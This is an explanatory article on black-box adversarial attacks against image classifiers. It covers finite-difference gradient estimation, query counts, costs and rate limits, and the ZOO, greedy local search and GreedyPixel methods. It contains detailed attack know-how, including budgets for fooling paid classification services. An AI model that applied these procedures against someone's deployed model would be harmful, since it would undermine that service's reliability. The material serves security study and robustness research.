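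If the direction in the small model is 0.6 for a, 0 for b and 0.8 for c, the slope along it should be 0.6 × 0.3558 + 0.8 × 0.0889, or 0.2846. If the code is wrong, the measured and calculated slopes will almost certainly disagree for a random direction, but the disagreement isn't enough to identify which input's slope is wrong. PyTorch can then run the slow version to find it.

An attacker can make the same two queries and learn that the slope is 0.2846, but countless gradients would give that slope. Gradient checking can reject a wrong gradient with one measurement because it already has a candidate to test. The attacker has no candidate, and needs d measurements to recover a gradient with d independent components.

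An attacker has no computed slope to compare the estimates with, so they can only check them indirectly. They can try other probe steps, or use the estimates to change the input and see whether the loss moves in the expected direction. If it doesn't, the estimates may be poor, or the change may have been too large for even good estimates to apply.

Limited precision in the loss can be a more serious problem for the attacker. In a worked example, Fei-Fei and colleagues raise one weight at a time by 0.0001 and show the loss to five decimal places. For the first weight, the loss falls from 1.25347 to 1.25322, which gives a slope of −2.5. For the third weight, the loss doesn't change, so the slope comes out as zero. At that precision and step size, a slope as large as 0.05 could easily be rounded to zero. A programmer can print more digits, but an attacker whose target rounds its scores can't,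 and has to use a larger probe step.

An attacker can tolerate some errors that a programmer can't. If a backward pass returns twice the correct gradient, the relative error is 0.5 and the code fails the check. An attacker who made the same mistake and used sign steps would produce the same adversarial example as with the correct gradient.

### Why nobody trains a large network this way

A full numerical gradient takes two forward passes per parameter. OPT-1.3B, a fairly small language model by current standards, has about 1.3 billion parameters, so one gradient would take about 2.6 billion forward passes. At a thousandth of a second each, that is about 30 days of computing for a single training step, and training takes many steps.

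Backpropagation computes the whole gradient with only as much computation as a few forward passes, whatever the value of N. Mathematicians call the general method reverse-mode automatic differentiation and its efficiency the cheap gradient principle. The review *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) traces the principle to Phil Wolfe's observation, published in 1982, that the ratio of the computation needed for a gradient to that needed for the function has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of parameters.

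The Baur–Strassen theorem of 1983 puts a number on that limit. It concerns polynomials, which a computer can evaluate with additions and multiplications alone. As stated in *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024), for any polynomial f,

S(∇f) ≤ 5 · S(f)

where S is the size of the smallest circuit that does the calculation. The bound is the same for three variables as for a billion.

Counting the operations for one multiplication shows where a factor of 5 can come from. The forward pass multiplies two numbers, u and v, which is one operation. The local slopes are v and u, which the computer already has. The backward pass multiplies the arriving slope by each of them and adds each result to a running total, because u and v may also feed other operations. These two multiplications and two additions bring the total to five operations instead of one. An addition takes no more than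 this. If every step in a calculation takes at most five times as many operations, so does the whole calculation.

*On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (2022) applies this kind of count to programs with kinks, including ReLU networks. The bound is the largest ratio for any single operation in the program, so it depends on the kinds of operation the network uses, not on its number of parameters.

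The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) gives the constant a guaranteed limit of 6 and a typical value of 2 to 3, while the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) says that it is often about 4 to 5. For OPT-1.3B, central differences take over 400 million times as much computation as backpropagation, even if the constant is 6.

The saving comes from applying the chain rule backwards. Applying it forwards, by tracking how each intermediate result depends on the parameters, is also exact, but the amount of computation grows with N, as it does with finite differences. Working backwards takes less computation because a loss is a single number, so each intermediate result needs only one slope. If the function has several outputs, the computation for this reverse mode grows with the number of outputs.

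### Why the attacker pays the higher price

The backward pass needs information that a score-access attacker doesn't have. In the small model, the attacker sees p = 0.7685. If they guess that the last operation is a sigmoid, they can work out its local slope, p(1 − p), from the score alone. The next step back requires the weights 2, −1 and 0.5, which the attacker doesn't know. In a deeper network, the backward pass also requires the intermediate results from every layer, which the service never returns.

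The attacker therefore has to use finite differences, but the number of queries depends on the number of input values, not the number of parameters. A digit with 784 pixels takes 1,568 queries per gradient, whether the network has a thousand weights or a billion. This makes the method practical for attacking networks that are too large to train with it.

Theory supports the idea that the number of queries needed grows with the number of inputs. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yu. E. Nesterov's work on optimisation, compares methods for minimising smooth convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and have no false minima. With n variables, the survey's method that uses only pairs of function values needs on the order of n times as many calls as the best gradient method. Over a moderate range of accuracies, no method of that kind can improve on this order.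 A network's loss isn't convex and an attacker doesn't need its exact minimum, so the result is only a guide to how many queries an attack will need.

### Training by forward passes alone

Backpropagation saves time but uses more memory. The backward pass needs results from the forward pass, so the computer must keep a record of them, which *Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) calls a tape. In the worst case, this record grows in proportion to the number of operations in the forward pass. The computer can recompute some results instead of storing them, but that takes extra time.

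For a large language model, this can require more memory than a graphics processor has. Some researchers therefore use only forward passes to fine-tune models, which means training an existing model further on a particular task. MeZO, a popular method, moves all the weights at once in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and updates them according to the difference in the loss. Each update takes two forward passes instead of 2N, but the gradient estimate is very noisy and gets noisier as the number of weights increases.

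*Powering Up Zeroth-Order Training via Subspace Gradient Orthogonalization* (Lang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ZO-Muon, which reduces the noise in the gradient estimate in two ways. It limits the random directions to a much smaller space, because gradients during fine-tuning mostly vary in only a few directions. It then processes the noisy estimate to bring out its overall structure instead of trusting each value separately. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, ZO-Muon matched MeZO's performance with 24.7% of the queries.

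Both methods in that comparison avoid backpropagation, so the saving isn't evidence that either can match it. Lang and colleagues report that earlier forward-only methods remain significantly less accurate, and that the same kind of gradient estimation is useful in black-box settings. With enough memory, people who fine-tune this way could use backpropagation, but a black-box attacker still couldn't because they lack access to the model's internals.

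## How many queries do the trials take, and how exact must they be?

The number of queries in an attack is the number in one round of trials multiplied by the number of steps. For an input with d values, a full round of forward differences takes d + 1 queries and a full round of central differences takes 2d. An attack with T steps therefore takes

T · (d + 1) queries with forward differences, or T · 2d with central differences.

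| Images and model | Input values (d) | One round, forward | One round, central | Ten steps, central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 784 | 785 | 1,568 | 15,680 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 3,072 | 3,073 | 6,144 | 61,440 |
| ImageNet photographs, Inception-v3 | 268,203 | 268,204 | 536,406 | 5,364,060 |

Doubling the width and height of an image quadruples the number of queries needed. The number of classes makes no difference, because every answer contains the scores for all of them. An attacker can use a single round of queries to compute the gradient of any loss based on those scores, so choosing a different target class takes no new queries until the image changes.

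Forward differences take about half as many queries as central differences but have a larger truncation error. They also query the unchanged image, which shows whether the previous step fooled the model. Central differences need one extra query per step for that check.

### Hours and money

Chen and colleagues report that one evaluation of Inception-v3 takes tens of milliseconds on a single graphics processor. At 30 milliseconds per evaluation, one round of central differences takes about 4.5 hours, and ten steps take about 45 hours. A remote service would add the time to send each image and answer over the network.

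Suppose, for illustration, that the service charges one dollar per thousand images. Altering one photograph then costs $536 for one round and $5,364 for ten steps. Ten steps on an MNIST digit would cost $16 and take about eight minutes.

Ten steps may not be enough, since Chen and colleagues note that a targeted attack sometimes needs hundreds. With 300 steps, the attack on Inception-v3 would take 161 million queries and 56 days, and would cost $161,000. Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Hybrid Batch Attacks* that each query also increases the attacker's risk of exposure.

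Running queries in parallel can save time but not money. Each of the 2d images in a round is the current image with one value raised or lowered, so the attacker knows them all before the round begins and can send them at once. With 1,000 queries running side by side, a round on Inception-v3 would take about 16 seconds instead of 4.5 hours.

Successive steps can't run in parallel, because each one starts from a point that depends on the previous step's gradient. At 16 seconds each, ten steps would take just under three minutes. Gasnikov and Lobanov (2024), in *Survey of modern results in gradient free convex optimization*, therefore judge such methods separately on the total number of function evaluations and the number of consecutive iterations.

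A rate limit, which caps the number of queries in a given period, removes most of this advantage. At ten queries per second, one round on Inception-v3 takes 15 hours and ten steps take more than six days, however many machines the attacker uses under the same account. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) calculates that a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels needs 120,001 queries with forward differences or 240,000 with central ones. It concludes that no service would allow this many in a manageable time.

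That conclusion is too strong for a single gradient. At 30 milliseconds per query and with no rate limit, 240,000 queries take two hours. The conclusion is more convincing for a whole attack with many steps, or for a service that allows one query per second, where the same queries would take nearly three days.

### Why fewer trials leave the gradient undetermined

An attacker needs d measurements to recover an arbitrary gradient, however cleverly they choose the trials. Each trial gives the dot product of the gradient and the direction tried, which is one linear equation in d unknown slopes. As Ilyas and colleagues set it out, k such trials give k equations:

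A · g = y

Each row of A is a direction the attacker tried, g is the unknown gradient, and y lists the measured slopes. In the simplest case, the attacker tests one pixel at a time, so each equation contains a single unknown.

The earlier three-input model shows what happens when k is smaller than d. Suppose the attacker raises a and b together, then b and c together. The first trial gives the sum of the slopes for a and b, 0.178. The second gives the sum for b and c, −0.089. The true gradient satisfies both equations, but so do these:

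| | Slope for a | Slope for b | Slope for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | 0.356 | −0.178 | 0.089 |
| Also fits | 0.178 | 0 | −0.089 |
| Also fits | 0.078 | 0.100 | −0.189 |
| Shortest that fits | 0.148 | 0.030 | −0.119 |

Two equations leave a line of possible answers, and c has the wrong sign in three of the four shown. A third trial in an independent direction would leave only one answer. For an Inception-v3 image, 1,000 trials leave 267,203 dimensions undetermined. Berahas and colleagues point out that, in general, finite differences can't guarantee any accuracy with fewer than n well-chosen directions for n variables.

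Extra knowledge about the gradient can replace some of the missing equations. If nearly all the slopes were zero, a signal-processing technique called compressive sensing could find the few large ones from far fewer than d measurements. Ilyas and colleagues rejected this approach because, as far as they knew, the gradients of image classifiers don't have so many zeros. Later attacks use other regularities, such as the similar slopes of neighbouring pixels, to reduce the number of queries.

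An incomplete estimate of the gradient can still be useful. The last row of the table is the shortest gradient that fits both measurements. It has the wrong signs for b and c, but moving the input a small distance in that direction raises p, because this estimate is the part of the true gradient that lies in the space spanned by the tested directions.

### What optimisation theory proves

Since one trial provides so little information, an attacker might hope to take many steps with few queries each instead of a few steps with many queries each. Researchers in optimisation theory have studied this trade-off, mostly for convex functions.

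Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, analysed a method that needs only two function values per step. It draws a random direction u, with each component from a bell curve, and estimates the gradient as

[f(x + hu) − f(x)] / h · u

For a smooth function and a small h, this estimate is almost exactly right on average. A single estimate is poor because it can only point along u, and in many dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. Nesterov shows that, as h shrinks to zero, the squared length of the estimate averages at most n + 4 times that of the gradient, where n is the number of variables. For an Inception-v3 image, the estimate can therefore be about 500 times too long, with nearly all of that length perpendicular to the gradient.

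A gradient method that took its usual step along such an estimate would go far off course. Nesterov's method takes steps about n times smaller, so it needs about n times as many. Nesterov and Spokoiny (2015) state in the journal version of *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* that the method usually needs at most n times more iterations than standard gradient methods.

The constant in front of n matters too. Nesterov tried the random method on a quadratic test function and counted its steps in blocks of n. At the strictest accuracy in one comparison, the ordinary gradient method took 7,654 steps and the random method took about 31,058 blocks, roughly four times as many. Nesterov thought the proof's cautious step size probably explained the factor of four. Each random step needs two function values, so the random method used about 8n values for every step of the gradient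 method. Estimating the gradient by forward differences, one variable at a time, would have needed only n + 1 values per step, several times fewer on this function.

Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, proved that the dependence on the dimension d is unavoidable in a related setting. The function there is a convex average over random data, and at each step the algorithm gets its values at two points for the same random sample. After k steps, the error is proportional to 1/√k with gradients and to √(d/k) with pairs of values, so reaching the same error with pairs takes d times as many steps. They also proved that no algorithm using such pairs can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

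Their lower bound uses linear functions whose slopes have hidden signs, with random noise obscuring them. Every sign the algorithm gets wrong leaves it at least a fixed amount further from the minimum. To finish close to the minimum, it has to identify nearly all d signs, but each noisy pair of values gives little information about any one of them.

Testing more directions per step doesn't reduce the total number of queries. With m directions per step, the error after k steps is proportional to √((1 + d/m)/k). When m equals d, the error is only √2 times the error with full gradients, but each step takes about d evaluations, so the total is of the same order as with fewer directions. An attacker who can send queries in parallel would still prefer to test many directions per step, because this takes fewer steps and the steps must run one after another.

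The two values must also use the same random sample. If the sample changes between them, the number of steps needed for error ε can grow from about d/ε² to at least order d²/ε². An attacker faces a similar problem when a target adds fresh noise to each answer, and may have to repeat queries to average out the noise.

Neural networks violate the assumptions behind these results. Many have kinks, and for functions with kinks, Nesterov's guarantee for finite differences worsens from n times as many steps to on the order of n² times as many. Duchi and colleagues reduced this factor to roughly n log n by first shifting each trial's starting point by a small random amount, so that the trial is unlikely to start right beside a kink.

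A network's loss isn't convex either, which is a bigger problem. For smooth nonconvex functions, Nesterov proved that about n/ε² steps are enough to bring the gradient's typical length down to ε. This guarantees only a point where the loss is nearly flat, which may not be an adversarial example.

The theorems also cover the worst case among all functions of a given kind, while an attacker only has to fool one model and can stop as soon as the model's answer changes.

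### How much of the gradient is enough?

Ilyas and colleagues tested how many correct signs an attack needs. They applied the fast gradient sign method to 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet, using the correct sign for a chosen percentage of the values and a random +1 or −1 for the rest. They picked the values that got correct signs at random in one version and by largest slope in another. They counted how many images the classifier got wrong after a single step with ε = 0.05.

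With a random 20% of the signs set correctly, the classifier misclassified more than 60% of the images.

About 60% of all the signs agreed with the true gradient, compared with 50% for guesswork. A random sign is right half the time, so the 80% of values with random signs added 40 percentage points of correct signs to the 20 from the other values.

The straight-line approximation behind the sign method explains why such a small advantage can be enough. If a share q of the signs is right, regardless of how large the slopes are, the expected rise in the loss is

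(2q − 1) · ε · (sum of the sizes of all d slopes)

Each correct sign adds its slope's contribution to the rise in loss and each wrong one subtracts it, so with q = 0.6 the loss rises a fifth as much as it would with perfect signs. The step at ε = 0.05 should therefore raise the loss about as much as a perfect step at ε = 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph with a perfect step of 0.007, so a fifth of the full effect can plausibly be enough to fool a classifier often.

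A list of signs that is 60% right is a very poor estimate by the standards of gradient checking. Its cosine similarity with the correct list is only 0.2, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. However the attacker rescales it, its distance from the correct list is at least 98% of that list's length. Berahas and colleagues analyse methods that keep the error below a chosen fraction of the gradient's length, and this estimate would meet that condition only if the fraction were 0.98 or more.

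Ilyas and colleagues therefore redefine the attacker's task as finding, with a limited number of queries, a direction whose dot product with the true gradient is as large as possible. The dot product is the rate at which the loss rises along that direction, so an estimate can be wrong about most of the individual slopes and still give a direction that raises the loss.

Which signs the attacker gets right also matters. If the slopes followed a bell curve centred on zero, the largest 20% by size would account for about 44% of the total size, so getting their signs right would raise the loss more than twice as much as getting a random 20% right. The attacker doesn't know in advance which slopes are largest, but finite-difference errors tend to flip the signs of the smallest slopes, which contribute least, so they do less damage than the same number of random errors.

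The experiment is limited as evidence about real attacks because Ilyas and colleagues took the correct signs from the true gradient, which a black-box attacker doesn't have. The attack was also untargeted, and a targeted attack may need a better estimate. The 60% is the share of images misclassified after the step, which may include some that the classifier would have got wrong anyway. Ilyas and colleagues infer that an attack with many steps would probably also succeed with a largely imperfect gradient. This is plausible, because each new estimate gives the attacker another chance to make progress, but the single-step experiment didn't test it.

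An attacker could imitate the experiment by running central differences on a random fifth of the pixel values and leaving the rest unchanged. Changing the rest in random directions would add visible noise but raise the loss very little on average. For Inception-v3, this attack takes about 107,000 queries per step, or 54 minutes at 30 milliseconds per query.

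## What did attacks that test one value at a time achieve?

Even a partial round of trials uses many queries if the attacker repeats it at every step. Two early attacks, greedy local search and ZOO, used fewer queries per step by altering the image after testing only some of its values. Bhagoji and colleagues instead ran a full round at every step and used the results to change all the pixels at once.

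### Greedy local search

In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) first tried changing one random pixel strongly and checking whether the label changed. On small images, a few attempts were often enough. On large photographs, they had to change about 50 random pixels at a time. The attack needs only the label, but it can push pixel values outside the permitted range.

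Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan then replaced the random choice with a search guided by the correct class's score. The published version of their paper, *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, gives the full procedure. In the first round, the attacker picks 10% of the pixels at random as candidates. For each candidate, the attacker submits a copy of the image with only that pixel changed and records the correct class's score. The attacker then alters the five pixels whose trials lowered the score most. The next round's candidates are the pixels in squares around those five, about 10 pixels on a side. A pixel that has just been altered is excluded from the next 30 rounds. The search ends when the label changes or after 150 rounds.

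These trials resemble forward differences, but the attacker only ranks the results, without dividing by a probe step. The probes are also large, and the attacker enlarges them when the correct class's average score stays close to 1 and shrinks them when it falls below about 0.3. This probably helps against saturation.

One weakness is that the attacker makes a different change from the one tested. In a trial, the attacker sets the pixel's colour values to a fixed size and keeps their signs. In the update, the attacker multiplies the original values by a constant between 0 and 2, and any value that leaves the permitted range re-enters at the other end. On a scale from −1 to 1, with a constant of 1.5, a value of 0.8 becomes 1.2 and wraps round to −0.8, a dark value that the attacker never tested.

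The search still worked well on small images. On CIFAR-10, it raised one network's error rate from 11.65% to 97.63% while changing an average of 3.75% of the pixels, or about 38 of 1,024. On MNIST, the error rate rose from 0.33% to 91.42%. On STL-10, which has larger photographs, it rose only from 29.81% to 58.17%, so the search fooled the network on about 40% of the images it had classified correctly. One ImageNet network's error rate rose from 58.27% to 93.59%, so the search fooled it on about 85% of those it had classified correctly. Targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded on 21% to 72% of images, depending on the target class.

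Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's comparison with the fast gradient sign method, a white-box attack, is less convincing. The method raised the error rate to only 1.65% on one of their MNIST networks and succeeded on no images on several others. Goodfellow and colleagues had reached 89.4% with it on a different MNIST network. The two groups scaled their pixels differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the baseline looks unusually weak.

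Bhagoji and colleagues estimated that greedy local search takes 75,000 queries per image, based on 500 trials per round for 150 rounds. The 500 trials match the number of candidate pixels in five 10-by-10 squares, but 150 rounds is the maximum, and only a failed attack would use them all. The search changes five pixels per round, so changing 38 pixels takes about eight rounds. With 102 trials in the first round and 500 in each later round, a typical successful attack on CIFAR-10 probably took about 3,600 queries. The same calculation gives about 26,000 for the ImageNet network, where the search changed about 216 pixels.

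Suya and colleagues left greedy local search out of their experiments because its reported query efficiency was not competitive with gradient-based attacks. That may be unfair on small images, since its 3,600 queries are fewer than the 6,144 needed for one full round of central differences on CIFAR-10. But greedy local search can move a pixel anywhere within the valid range. It changes few pixels by large amounts, which an L-infinity budget of ordinary size would forbid.

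### ZOO's loss and its updates

ZOO, short for zeroth order optimisation, uses slopes rather than rankings. Chen and colleagues adapted it from the white-box attack of Carlini and Wagner, which looks for the smallest alteration that works instead of spending a fixed budget. For a target class t, the attacker minimises

‖x − x₀‖² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ log F(x)ᵢ − log F(x)ₜ , 0 )

The first term is the squared L2 distance from the original image x₀. The second is the gap between the highest log-score among the other classes and the target's log-score. In the earlier example, with scores of 0.70 for "cat" and 0.25 for "dog", the gap for the target "dog" is 1.03. Once "dog" catches up, the second term stays at zero, so further progress has to come from making the alteration smaller.

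The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to fooling the model relative to keeping the image close to the original. If c is too small, the attack barely changes the image and never fools the model, and if c is too large, it changes the image more than necessary. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues used a binary search to find the best c for each image, running the attack up to nine times.

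ZOO uses coordinate descent, which improves a few values at a time instead of estimating the whole gradient. In each iteration, the attacker picks 128 values at random, estimates their slopes with central differences (h = 0.0001) and updates those values. An iteration therefore takes 256 queries, whatever the size of the image. A full gradient step on an image of 64 by 64 pixels would take 24,576 queries.

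Chen and colleagues tried two rules for turning a slope into an update. One is Adam, a standard method for training networks, which keeps two running averages for each value, one of its past slopes and one of their squares. The update is the step size η times the first average divided by the square root of the second, with a correction for values that have had few visits. On the first visit, the corrected averages equal the slope and its square, so the value moves by exactly η against the sign of the slope. Later steps stay close to η if successive estimates agree and shrink if they conflict. For example, if the slope is 1 on the first visit and −1 on the second, the second update is only about a twentieth of η.

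The other rule is Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature. On a parabola, the result is exactly the distance to the lowest point, so in principle the method can choose a suitable step for each value. Estimating the curvature takes only one extra query per iteration, because the estimates for all 128 values use the same score of the unchanged image. Where the estimated curvature is zero or negative, ZOO uses the slope alone.

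The results for small images come from 200 untargeted attacks on each dataset and 900 targeted ones, in which Chen and colleagues tried to get each of 100 images classified as each of the nine other classes.

| Attack | White-box success (L2 distortion) | ZOO with Adam | ZOO with Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 100% (1.48) | 100% (1.50) | 100% (1.52) |
| MNIST, targeted | 100% (2.01) | 98.9% (1.99) | 98.9% (2.06) |
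| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 100% (0.18) | 100% (0.20) | 100% (0.24) |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 100% (0.38) | 96.8% (0.40) | 97.0% (0.54) |

With Adam, the untargeted alterations were 1% larger than the white-box ones on MNIST and 11% larger on CIFAR-10. The targeted alterations on MNIST were slightly smaller than the white-box ones, but ZOO failed on some of the attacks that the white-box method completed, so this doesn't show that estimated gradients are better than exact ones.

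### Why did Newton's method do no better?

Newton's method uses more information about each value than Adam does, yet it succeeded about equally often and produced larger alterations, by 36% in the targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. Rounding error may be the reason, though Chen and colleagues didn't test this. With h = 0.0001 and 32-bit precision, as in the earlier example, rounding can shift a slope estimate by only 0.0006 but a curvature estimate by as much as 24.

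The true curvature may be much smaller than that. The squared distance adds exactly 2 to the curvature for each pixel value. In a network made of ReLUs and other straight-line operations, the difference in log-scores adds nothing unless a probe crosses a kink. If c is 1, rounding can turn a curvature of 2 into 26, which makes the step 13 times too short, or into −22, which makes ZOO ignore the curvature. A probe centred on a kink where the slope jumps by 1 gives an estimated curvature of 1/h, or 10,000, so the pixel value barely changes.

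Adam's advantage could also come from the fact that it uses earlier slopes, which Newton's method does not. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report on their code page, *ZOO Attack*, that Adam usually works better once tuned but that Newton's method is more stable close to the best solution. If rounding were the only problem, Newton's method would probably be unreliable there too.

Chen and colleagues used the same probe step, h, throughout, so their results don't show which explanation is right. Rerunning both versions with a larger step would help. At h = 0.01, the possible rounding error in the curvature falls from 24 to 0.0024, so Newton's method should improve noticeably if rounding was holding it back. A newer implementation of the Adam version, *holisticai.robustness.attackers.ZooAttack* in Holistic AI's model-testing library, has a default probe step of 0.2, which is 2,000 times larger than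 theirs.

Limited precision also affected another part of the attack. To keep pixels within the valid range, Carlini and Wagner had replaced each one with a tanh function of a new variable that can take any value. The tanh curve is nearly flat close to black and white, where most MNIST pixels lie, so the estimated slopes vanished there. For MNIST, Chen and colleagues therefore worked on the pixels directly and clipped them after each update. They kept the tanh for CIFAR-10, where it made the attack faster.

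### How many queries did ZOO use?

Chen and colleagues reported ZOO's running time in minutes and iterations, not queries, and later query counts disagree. Bhagoji and colleagues give about 1.5 million queries per image for MNIST and 510,000 for CIFAR-10, but in the supplement to the same paper they give 770,000 for MNIST. The attack's settings suggest that these figures count either one or two runs. On MNIST, one run of 3,000 iterations takes 768,000 queries, which matches the lower figure, and two runs take 1.5 million. On CIFAR-10, two runs of 1,000 iterations take 512,000. A complete search over nine values of c could take up to 6.9 million queries on MNIST, though ZOO stops a run early when the loss hasn't fallen for 100 iterations.

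Coordinate descent needs few queries per step, but the whole attack still needs many, since even one MNIST run tests each of the 784 pixels about 490 times. ZOO uses many of its queries to reduce the distortion after it has already fooled the model, so an attacker who would accept a more visible alteration could stop sooner.

### Making large photographs manageable

A photograph sized for Inception-v3 has 268,203 values, so visiting each one once takes about 2,100 iterations at 128 values per iteration. Chen and colleagues therefore searched for a small noise image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colours, which has only 3,072 values. They enlarged it to 299 by 299 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly between neighbouring pixels, and added it to the full-resolution photograph. Each trial still changes one value of the noise image, but this brightens or darkens a soft patch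 of the photograph up to about 19 pixels wide.

With a limit of 1,500 iterations, ZOO fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of 150 photographs in untargeted attacks. Each attack used at most 192,000 slope estimates, or 384,000 evaluations of the model, and took about 20 minutes. Chen and colleagues point out that 192,000 is less than the number of values in the photograph. The attack needs fewer estimates because it searches a smaller space of 3,072 values, and 192,000 is enough to test each of them about 62 times.

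The white-box attack succeeded on every photograph with an average L2 distortion of 0.37, compared with 1.20 for ZOO. Some of the gap may come from the patches, which can't follow fine detail, and some from limiting the iterations and setting c to 10 for every image. Chen and colleagues expected longer runs to raise the success rate and reduce distortion. Suya and colleagues report that ZOO averaged over 2 million queries on ImageNet, compared with 384,000 here. Their figure probably doesn't refer to this experiment, because they describe each iteration as testing every value, while ZOO tests only a batch.

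A small noise image may not contain any alteration that works, but a large one takes longer to search. Chen and colleagues therefore started with a small noise image and enlarged it whenever progress slowed, keeping the alteration found so far. They call this a hierarchical attack. They tested it on a photograph of a bagel on which the untargeted attack had failed. Inception-v3 classified the photograph as a bagel with 97% confidence and gave their chosen target, "grand piano", a score of 0.0006%.

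| Iterations | Noise image | Values to search | Average visits per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2,000 | 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | 83 |
| 2,001 to 10,000 | 64 × 64 × 3 | 12,288 | 83 |
| 10,001 to 15,227 | 128 × 128 × 3 | 49,152 | 14 |

The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million evaluations. At the illustrative price of one dollar per thousand images, these would cost about $3,900. That many evaluations would be enough for only seven full rounds of central differences on the original pixels.

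In the larger spaces, ZOO switched from picking values uniformly to importance sampling, which tests some values more often than others. Pixels near the main object usually matter more than those in the corners, and the alteration found so far shows where the important ones are. Chen and colleagues divided the image into regions, found the largest change in each, and tested values more often in regions that had already changed a lot. The red values of the bagel, for instance, had changed more than the green and blue ones, so ZOO tested them more often.

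Chen and colleagues measured each technique's contribution by repeating the attack without it. Without the hierarchical schedule, the attack had not succeeded after 20,000 iterations. Without importance sampling, it first succeeded at iteration 17,403, about 560,000 evaluations later than with it. The last technique was to clear Adam's running averages after the first success. The only remaining task was then to reduce the distortion, but the averages still contained old slopes that pushed the image further towards "grand piano". Clearing them reduced the final distortion slightly, from 3.48 to 3.43.

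All of this evidence comes from a single image, and the attack barely succeeded. "Grand piano" became the top class with a score of just over 0.6%, while "bagel" fell to about 0.6%, so the model must have spread nearly all of its confidence across the other 998 classes. A service that rejects low-confidence answers would probably have rejected this one.

### Estimated slopes in the sign formula

Bhagoji and colleagues used a simpler method. They put the signs of their central differences into the fast gradient sign method, either in one step or in several small ones. The budget was 0.3 per pixel on MNIST and 8 brightness levels on CIFAR-10, and each small step was 0.01 or one level. In untargeted attacks with the logit loss, taking several steps improved on the single-step success rates given earlier:

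| Images | Steps | Queries | Success | Average L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 1,568 | 92.9% | 6.1 |
| MNIST | 40 | 62,720 | 100% | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 6,144 | 86.0% | 410.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 61,440 | 100% | 65.7 |

The CIFAR-10 distortions look large because the pixel values run from 0 to 255. The attack with several steps also succeeded every time with exact gradients, at distortions of 2.1 and 66.1. For targeted attacks, the success rates with estimated and exact gradients were just as close. On MNIST, a single step succeeded on 29.9% of images with estimated gradients and 30.1% with exact ones, so it is a poor targeted attack even with a perfect gradient. Forty steps succeeded on 99.7% with estimated gradients and 99.6% with exact ones.

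The distortions also suggest that the CIFAR-10 attack used more queries than it needed. One step changes all 3,072 values by one level, which gives an L2 distortion of about 55, and the average final distortion was 66. Ten steps in random directions would have produced a distortion of about 175. Most images therefore probably stopped changing after a step or two, presumably because the attack had already succeeded. An attacker who checked the label after every step could have stopped after 6,000 to 12,000 queries instead of 61,440.

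These results can be compared with attacks that make no queries. According to the supplement by Bhagoji and colleagues, random changes of the same size as the single step fooled the MNIST network on 8.5% of images and the CIFAR-10 network on 19.4%, so the estimated signs contributed most of the effect. But some MNIST networks are easy to fool. On a second one, moving each digit towards the average image of the nearest other class succeeded 81.5% of the time. Transfer from a similar network fooled the CIFAR-10 network on 99.0% of images, although with about four times the distortion of the finite-difference attack. For targeted attacks, the best transfer result on the CIFAR-10 network was 80.3%, compared with 100% for finite differences.

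The finite-difference attack used about a twelfth as many queries as ZOO on MNIST, even taking the lower of the two counts for ZOO, 770,000. Its alterations were larger, with an average L2 size of 2.1 compared with 1.5. Bhagoji and colleagues call the distortion levels almost identical, which understates a difference of 40%. The two attacks also have different aims, because ZOO is designed to minimise L2 distance while the sign method only has to stay within an L-infinity budget. Bhagoji and colleagues also claim savings of up to 192 times over ZOO, but that figure is for a version of their attack that tests pixels in groups.

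### Testing pixels at full strength

Researchers still develop attacks that test one pixel at a time. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tries full-sized changes instead of estimating slopes. Each of a colour pixel's three values can go up or down by the full budget ε, which gives eight combinations. The attacker submits all eight, keeps the one that lowers the margin most, and moves on to the next pixel. Unlike greedy local search, this method tests exactly the change it makes. Because each change is as large as the budget, rounding matters much less than it does with a step of 0.0001.

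Restricting the attack to full-strength changes weakens it little, because strong attacks mostly make such changes anyway. In 1,000 adversarial examples from AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, 70.43% of the changes were full-strength. The loss never rises as the attack moves from pixel to pixel, and repeated passes end at a point where no change to a single pixel would lower it further. That point needn't be the best one, since changing two pixels together might still lower the loss.

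One pass over a CIFAR-10 image takes 8,192 queries, more than the 6,144 for a full round of central differences, but it produces a finished alteration rather than a gradient estimate for one step. A pass over a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels takes 401,408 queries, so the attacker uses a substitute model's gradient to rank the pixels and tests the most promising ones first. The attack can then succeed long before the pass is complete.

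## Can many values be tested at once?

An attacker doesn't have to test pixels one at a time. As in PyTorch's fast gradient check, they can move several values in the same trial and measure the slope of the loss along that direction, or directional derivative:

[f(x + h·v) − f(x − h·v)] / 2h ≈ g · v

Here g is the gradient, and the direction v lists how far each value moves, in units of the probe step h. In the earlier three-input model, the slopes are 0.3558 for a, −0.1779 for b and 0.0889 for c. Raising and then lowering all three inputs by 0.1 gives a slope of 0.2668, the sum of the three.

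Two queries still produce only one number, no matter how many values change at once. The methods below differ in which values they change together and how they divide that number among those values.

### Random groups of pixels

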